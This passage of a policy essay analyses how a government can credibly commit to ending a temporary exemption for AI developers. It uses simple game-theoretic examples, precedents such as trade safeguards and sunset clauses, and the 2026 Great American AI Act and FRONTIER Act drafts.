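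The measurements work best if officials use each for a different decision. They would use a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to decide whose models to test, the test result to decide who must take strict precautions, and revenue to decide who pays for the test. The Commission's power to add smaller models would also be worth copying. Together, these rules would cover all three developers without charging Birch more than it can afford. They would also cover many developers whose models turn out to be harmless. If 40 developers passed the compute threshold, testing one model from each would cost $80 million at the price assumed for Birch, and the shortage of qualified testers might limit testing more than the money would.

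## How can a government commit to ending it?

A government can choose a good measurement and still fail to act on it. It may sincerely promise to end the hands-off period in three years, but if developers aren't ready by then, an extension may look like the sensible choice. This problem is called time inconsistency. Developers can anticipate it, and a developer that expects an extension has little reason to prepare for the rules.

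*Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game* (Kiminori Matsuyama, 1990) models a government that temporarily protects a firm with a tariff so that it will invest and become competitive. If the firm hasn't invested by the deadline, opening the market would hurt the country as well as the firm, so the government prefers to extend the protection. The firm knows this and doesn't invest. *Time Inconsistency of Protectionist Programs* (Aaron Tornell, 1991) examines the same problem, in which the firm's failure to prepare gives the government a reason to protect it longer.

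Mill worried that protected industries would use their influence to keep their tariffs. But here, even an honest government that ignores lobbyists would extend the protection.

### A small game

Suppose a developer is exempt from a testing rule until a set date. It can prepare by hiring testers and building secure test environments, which costs it 3. If the developer isn't ready when the rule takes effect, it loses 8 because it has to withdraw products, and the government loses 5 because people rely on those products. If the government extends the exemption, it loses only 2, which is the harm that the rule would have prevented.

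| Developer | Government | Cost to developer | Cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares | Applies the rule | 3 | 0 |
| Prepares | Extends the exemption | 3 | 2 |
| Doesn't prepare | Applies the rule | 8 | 5 |
| Doesn't prepare | Extends the exemption | 0 | 2 |

The government decides after the developer has chosen whether to prepare. If the developer isn't ready, the government would lose 5 by enforcing the deadline and 2 by extending it, so it extends. The developer can therefore skip the preparation and lose nothing. The government loses 2, although it would have lost nothing if the developer had prepared. Both face the same choice at the next deadline, and after five extensions the government has lost 10.

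Now suppose that the political effort of passing an extension adds 4 to the government's loss from extending. It would then lose 6 by extending and 5 by letting the exemption lapse, so it would let the exemption lapse. The developer would rather lose 3 by preparing than 8 by not preparing, so it prepares. The government then applies the rule without loss and never has to carry out its threat.

The developer doesn't have to be certain that the exemption will end. If it thinks the chance of an extension is p, it expects to lose 8 × (1 − p) by not preparing, which is more than 3 as long as p is below 62.5 percent.

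Competition can help too. Suppose there are five developers, and each unprepared one adds 1 to the cost of applying the rule. Extending light-touch regulation costs 2 if there is no political effort. If four developers are ready, applying the rule costs at most 1, so the government will apply it, and the fifth has reason to prepare. If only one developer prepares, applying the rule costs 4, so the government will extend, and that developer has wasted its money. Either situation, with all developers preparing or none, can therefore sustain itself. A developer that has already paid to prepare also has a commercial reason to oppose an extension for its competitors.

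### Who has to act?

The political effort needed to pass a law can also keep an exemption in place. Suppose the exemption has no end date, so the government must pass a law to apply the rule. The government then loses 4 by ending the exemption, even if the developer is ready, and 2 by doing nothing. It therefore does nothing, and the developer has no reason to prepare. The United States is in roughly this position in December 2026, because federal forbearance has no end date and the White House accord sets no condition for becoming law.

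Each way of committing to an end therefore depends on who has to act, and on who can stop them.

| Device | How protection ends | Who can prolong it |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | Congress passes a law | Anyone able to block the law |
| Sunset clause | Nobody acts | Congress, by voting to extend |
| Declining schedule | Protection shrinks each year unless somebody acts | Congress, by rewriting the schedule |
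| Performance condition | Officials withdraw the benefit from a company that fails | Officials who overlook the failure |
| Automatic trigger | A measurement passes a set value | Whoever takes the measurement or can move the value |
| Independent review | Reviewers report, and Congress may also have to vote | The reviewers, or Congress if it can ignore them |
| States and courts | A state passes a law or a victim sues | Congress, by overriding state law |

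### Sunset clauses and what follows them

With a sunset clause, it takes political effort to extend an exemption rather than to end it, but Congress can make that effort very small. If attaching the extension to a spending bill cuts the effort from 4 to 1, the total loss from extending is 3 and the exemption survives. Congress has voted more than twenty times to extend the nuclear liability cap, the internet tax ban and the spaceflight learning period, and it has not let any of them end for good.

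Other sunset clauses have had mixed results. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers that the USA PATRIOT Act had granted temporarily. It kept renewing the other two until 2020, when they lapsed. The 1994 ban on many semiautomatic weapons ended on schedule in 2004. In Texas, the legislature must periodically renew most state agencies or they close. Most survive, but the state has abolished about 40 outright since 1977.

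These cases differ too much to give a renewal rate for AI. But in the weapons case, a well-organized industry wanted the law to expire. An industry that benefits from a temporary law will push to renew it, so a sunset clause is probably least reliable for the exemptions that most need one.

Much also depends on the default on expiry, the rules that apply if a temporary law lapses and nobody acts. If those rules would be intolerable, nobody will believe that the government will let them take effect. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the board that licenses doctors, and the governor called a special session to deal with it. If the default is too weak, expiry changes little. The end of the spaceflight learning period, for example, would not by itself create any new rules to protect passengers.

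A better default for AI would be a simple rule that legislators have already written, such as a duty to test models and report incidents. If the government's loss from applying the rule to an unprepared developer were only 1.5, compared with 2 from an extension, it would prefer to apply the rule even with no political obstacle to extending. The developer would then prepare if its loss from preparing were smaller than its loss from facing the rule unprepared.

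### A schedule that other countries enforce

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards combines several of these devices. A safeguard is an emergency tariff or import limit that a country may impose when a surge in imports seriously injures one of its industries. According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, a safeguard may last up to four years at first and eight in total. The country must relax it gradually if it lasts more than one year, and review it midway if it lasts more than three. After it ends, the country must wait as long as the safeguard lasted, or two years if that is longer, before imposing another on the same product.

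The agreement also permits an extension only if there is evidence that the industry is adjusting. This reverses the logic of the game, because a firm that has done nothing to adjust is not supposed to get more time.

Other countries help enforce the limits. An exporting country may retaliate with tariffs of its own, although it must wait three years if imports actually rose and the safeguard follows the rules. A government that wants to keep a safeguard beyond the first four years may therefore face retaliation that its own legislature can't stop.

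Governments had evaded the older, vaguer rules by asking exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily". The agreement banned these arrangements, and METI reports that governments had abolished the last of them by the end of 1999. Officials could similarly evade an AI law with a firm end date by choosing not to enforce the rules that followed.

Two special kinds of trade safeguard did end on time, one for textiles in 2004 and one for particular Chinese products in 2013. The importing countries could not have extended them on their own. No treaty gives other countries a similar say over how long the United States exempts its AI developers.

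METI adds that the agreement is said to follow the structure of Section 201 of the US Trade Act of 1974. Harley-Davidson used that law in 1983 to get protection from Japanese motorcycles. President Ronald Reagan raised the tariff on large motorcycles by 45 percentage points in the first year, and the increase fell to 35, 20, 15 and then 10 points in the following years. In 1987 he ended the extra tariff about six months early at Harley's request.

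Harley-Davidson is a rare case of a protected company giving up its protection, but it gave up only a few months of the tariff at its lowest rate and got excellent publicity. In *Did US Safeguards Resuscitate Harley-Davidson in the 1980s?* (2009), Taiju Kitano and Hiroshi Ohashi found that the tariff explained only a fraction of the company's recovery, because buyers didn't see large Japanese motorcycles as close substitutes for Harleys. They also found little evidence that protection had caused Harley to restructure. So a declining schedule can end on time, but Harley's recovery is weak evidence that the schedule made the company prepare for the end of protection.

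For AI, the equivalent of a falling tariff is a growing list of requirements. Developers might have to report incidents in the first year, run specified tests in the second and hire outside auditors in the third. Officials would then find out early whether a developer was preparing for the later requirements. Legislators could still rewrite the schedule. Colorado legislators postponed the start of a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a law that Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls less onerous and more friendly to business.

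### Conditions that a company has to keep meeting

From the mid-1960s, South Korea's government set export targets for products and firms, and President Park Chung-hee chaired monthly meetings on exports. Firms that exported successfully got cheap loans and other help, and firms that failed risked losing them. The government controlled the main banks, so it could cut off a firm's credit without new legislation.

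This threat was easier to believe than a threat to open the whole market, because the government gave help a little at a time and other exporters could replace one that failed. Exports were also hard to fake, because foreign customers had to want the goods. But a company could still sell abroad at a loss and recover the money from protected customers at home.

Park was an autocrat, and a democratic government could not and should not threaten companies as freely as he did. But it could make an exemption conditional. For example, a developer might be exempt from detailed rules only while it passed regular tests. Outsiders would have to run the tests, because the results would need to be as hard to fake as exports were.

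### Triggers and reviewers

An automatic trigger can end an exemption without a vote, but only if legislators leave the trigger in place. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of an American tax credit for clean electricity. Congress designed the credit to phase out once emissions from power generation fell below a set level. But in 2025 a different Congress brought forward the end of the credit for new wind and solar projects without waiting for emissions to fall that far. Legislators could just as easily repeal a trigger that would end an AI exemption, and the companies benefiting from the exemption would have more reason to ask them to.

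An independent reviewer has little power if Congress can ignore its advice, as it ignored RAND's advice on the spaceflight learning period. Congress gave reviewers more power when it wanted to close military bases, which local representatives fought to keep. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission proposed a list of closures. If the president approved the whole list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list. Four rounds of closures went through this way between 1991 and 2005.

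A commission on AI could work similarly. It would review the evidence on a fixed date, and its decision to end an exemption would take effect unless Congress voted to stop it. Just as local representatives could not rescue one base at a time, developers' allies could not quietly add an extension to a spending bill before the commission had reported. But Congress has to keep creating such commissions, and it has not authorized another round of base closures since 2005.

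### Leaving powers with states and courts

If states keep their powers, developers can't preserve an exemption just by blocking a bill in Congress. Any state with enough customers can end part of the exemption, and a victim can ask a court to apply existing law without waiting for anyone to decide that the industry has matured. State power is therefore a useful safeguard against federal inaction, though fifty sets of rules are a burden on developers.

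Preemption removes much of that safeguard. A temporary federal override of state law needs a more reliable end than most temporary laws because it prevents some of the people who could otherwise act from doing so. Congress has a detailed proposal for such an override.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026). States could still apply general law and regulate how people use models after release. The 2025 moratorium was much broader, though its supporters had offered to shorten it to five years, FPF reports.

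In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire auditors licensed by CAISI. The auditors would see unredacted records and judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate and whether it followed its own plan. The first audit would be due within a year and the rest every six months. Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over disasters involving models they had audited, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The quality of their work would therefore depend heavily on CAISI's supervision.

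The audits and reporting duties would also expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Cato Institute says the provisions establishing CAISI in law would expire too. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the first audits would be due by March 2028 and everything would end in March 2030, which would give the country about two years of audits.

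If Congress did nothing when the federal law expired, the federal duties would end and the states could regulate again. California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier models would probably become enforceable again, because preemption normally suspends a state law without repealing it. By default, then, developers would face the patchwork of state rules they want to escape.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defends the sunset clause as a way of forcing Congress to "remain engaged". That is plausible, because if the law lapsed, developers would lose their protection from the states and supporters of regulation would lose the federal audits. But for the same reason, both sides might support renewing it, and the temporary override could become permanent. The draft would also renew an expiring 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information until 2035,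 according to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

The short life of the audits may also discourage firms from becoming auditors. Suppose a firm must spend $20 million on experts and secure equipment and would then earn $6 million a year from audits. It needs three years and four months to recover its money, but the law guarantees only two years of work. The firm may therefore wait to see whether Congress renews the law. In 2030 there might be too few auditors, which opponents could cite as a reason to let the audits lapse. The Cato Institute warns more broadly that a complex system would depend on "volatile political winds" after three years.

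Congress could let the preemption expire but keep the audits. States would get their powers back automatically, and auditors could plan further ahead. Developers could fairly object that they accepted federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones and would end up with both. The matching end dates are part of the bargain, so strengthening the commitment this way might reduce support for the bill.

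### Who objected to the draft

Most of the opposition was to the preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor under state laws into "a federal ceiling". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Two union leaders called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the bill within hours.

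Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the draft is the best federal framework anyone has proposed but would do more harm than good as written. He notes that Illinois lets developers pay auditors without giving any agency clear power to set detailed standards for them, so auditors may compete to be lenient. CAISI could prevent that, but he expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice, not just its stated subject. Courts might strike down a law on child safety in chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

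Bullock's main concern is losing the state laws that legislators would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress blocks them and then fails to improve its own law, the country could be left with rules designed for the models of 2026. This is a strong objection to a broad override, though Bullock would accept a narrow one that displaced state laws only where federal rules replaced them.

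Another industry complaint came from NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, which said the audits could put trade secrets at risk. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). By contrast, the consumer group Public Citizen said the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Bullock likewise found it unclear what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor and then ignored its advice.

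The draft would let state attorneys general receive the audit reports and sue developers under the federal rules, so that, in Trahan's words, the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer could therefore delay a strong state case by filing a weak one of its own.

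Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would still override state safeguards, though a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases welcomed its narrower preemption. The bill would require only very large developers to have licensed auditors judge their precautions. Smaller developers above a lower threshold would need a yearly check that they were following their own frameworks.

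The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for coverage, but not lower them. The official could therefore exempt more developers by regulation, but lowering the thresholds to cover more of them would take an act of Congress. If dangerous models become cheaper to build, lowering the thresholds should be easier than raising them. The bill went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

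### What a rigid promise throws away

A government that binds itself too tightly may have to carry out a plan it has since learned is bad. Choi and colleagues show that certainty has a drawback even when it works. In their model, a government wants a company to invest early, but the company would rather wait to see what the policy will be.

Their example can be applied to a safety laboratory that costs a company $6 million and earns it $1 million in each of two years. In the second year the government will pay a subsidy, each dollar of which will cost the public $1 if the budget is healthy and $2 if it is tight. The two are equally likely. The company needs an average subsidy of $4 million to break even.

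The cheapest plan is to pay $8 million if the budget is healthy and nothing if it is tight, which costs the public $4 million on average. But the company would then wait a year and build only if the budget is healthy, because it would gain $3 million half the time and lose nothing otherwise. To make it build at once, the government has to promise $5 million if the budget is healthy and $3 million if it is tight. The average subsidy is still $4 million, but the average public cost rises to $5.5 million because the government now pays even when the budget is tight, when each dollar costs the public more.

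The government could avoid this extra $1.5 million if it could see when the company built its laboratory and pay only if the company built at once. It would then not need to promise so much certainty. This is another argument for having outsiders check developers' preparations during a hands-off period, because the government could then directly reward those who are preparing and keep more freedom to change its plans.

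Suppose the earlier game also includes a 20 percent chance that, by the deadline, officials discover a serious flaw in the testing rule, perhaps that the tests block safe models and miss dangerous ones. The government would then lose 9 by applying the rule, even if the developer were ready. It would still lose 2, plus any political effort, by granting an extension.

| Government's commitment | What happens | Average cost to government |
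|---|---|---|
| Extensions are easy | The developer never prepares, and the government always extends | 2.0 |
| Extensions take political effort of 4 | The developer prepares, and the government extends only after bad news | 1.2 |
| Extensions are impossible | The developer prepares, and the government applies even a bad rule | 1.8 |

The middle policy is best. The effort has to be more than 3, or the government will extend for an unprepared developer, and less than 7, or it won't extend even for a flawed rule. An absolute promise is better than none in this example, but it would be worse than none if the chance of bad news were above about 22 percent. A chance that high is plausible for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

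A legislature can't set political effort at exactly 4, but it can require a separate recorded vote on each extension, after a public report from independent reviewers. A later Congress could drop that requirement. The legislature can also limit the reasons for an extension, accepting evidence that a test doesn't work but not a developer's failure to prepare or an agency's failure to hire staff. Accepting either failure would reward the neglect that the deadline was meant to prevent.

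A law can also set when a duty takes effect without prescribing how to meet it. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing auditors instead of writing detailed technical standards into the statute. Auditors could then change their tests as models changed. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limits go further, because the limit itself can move. Both approaches give less reason to postpone the whole system when one part goes out of date, but both depend on a regulator that wants the rules to work.
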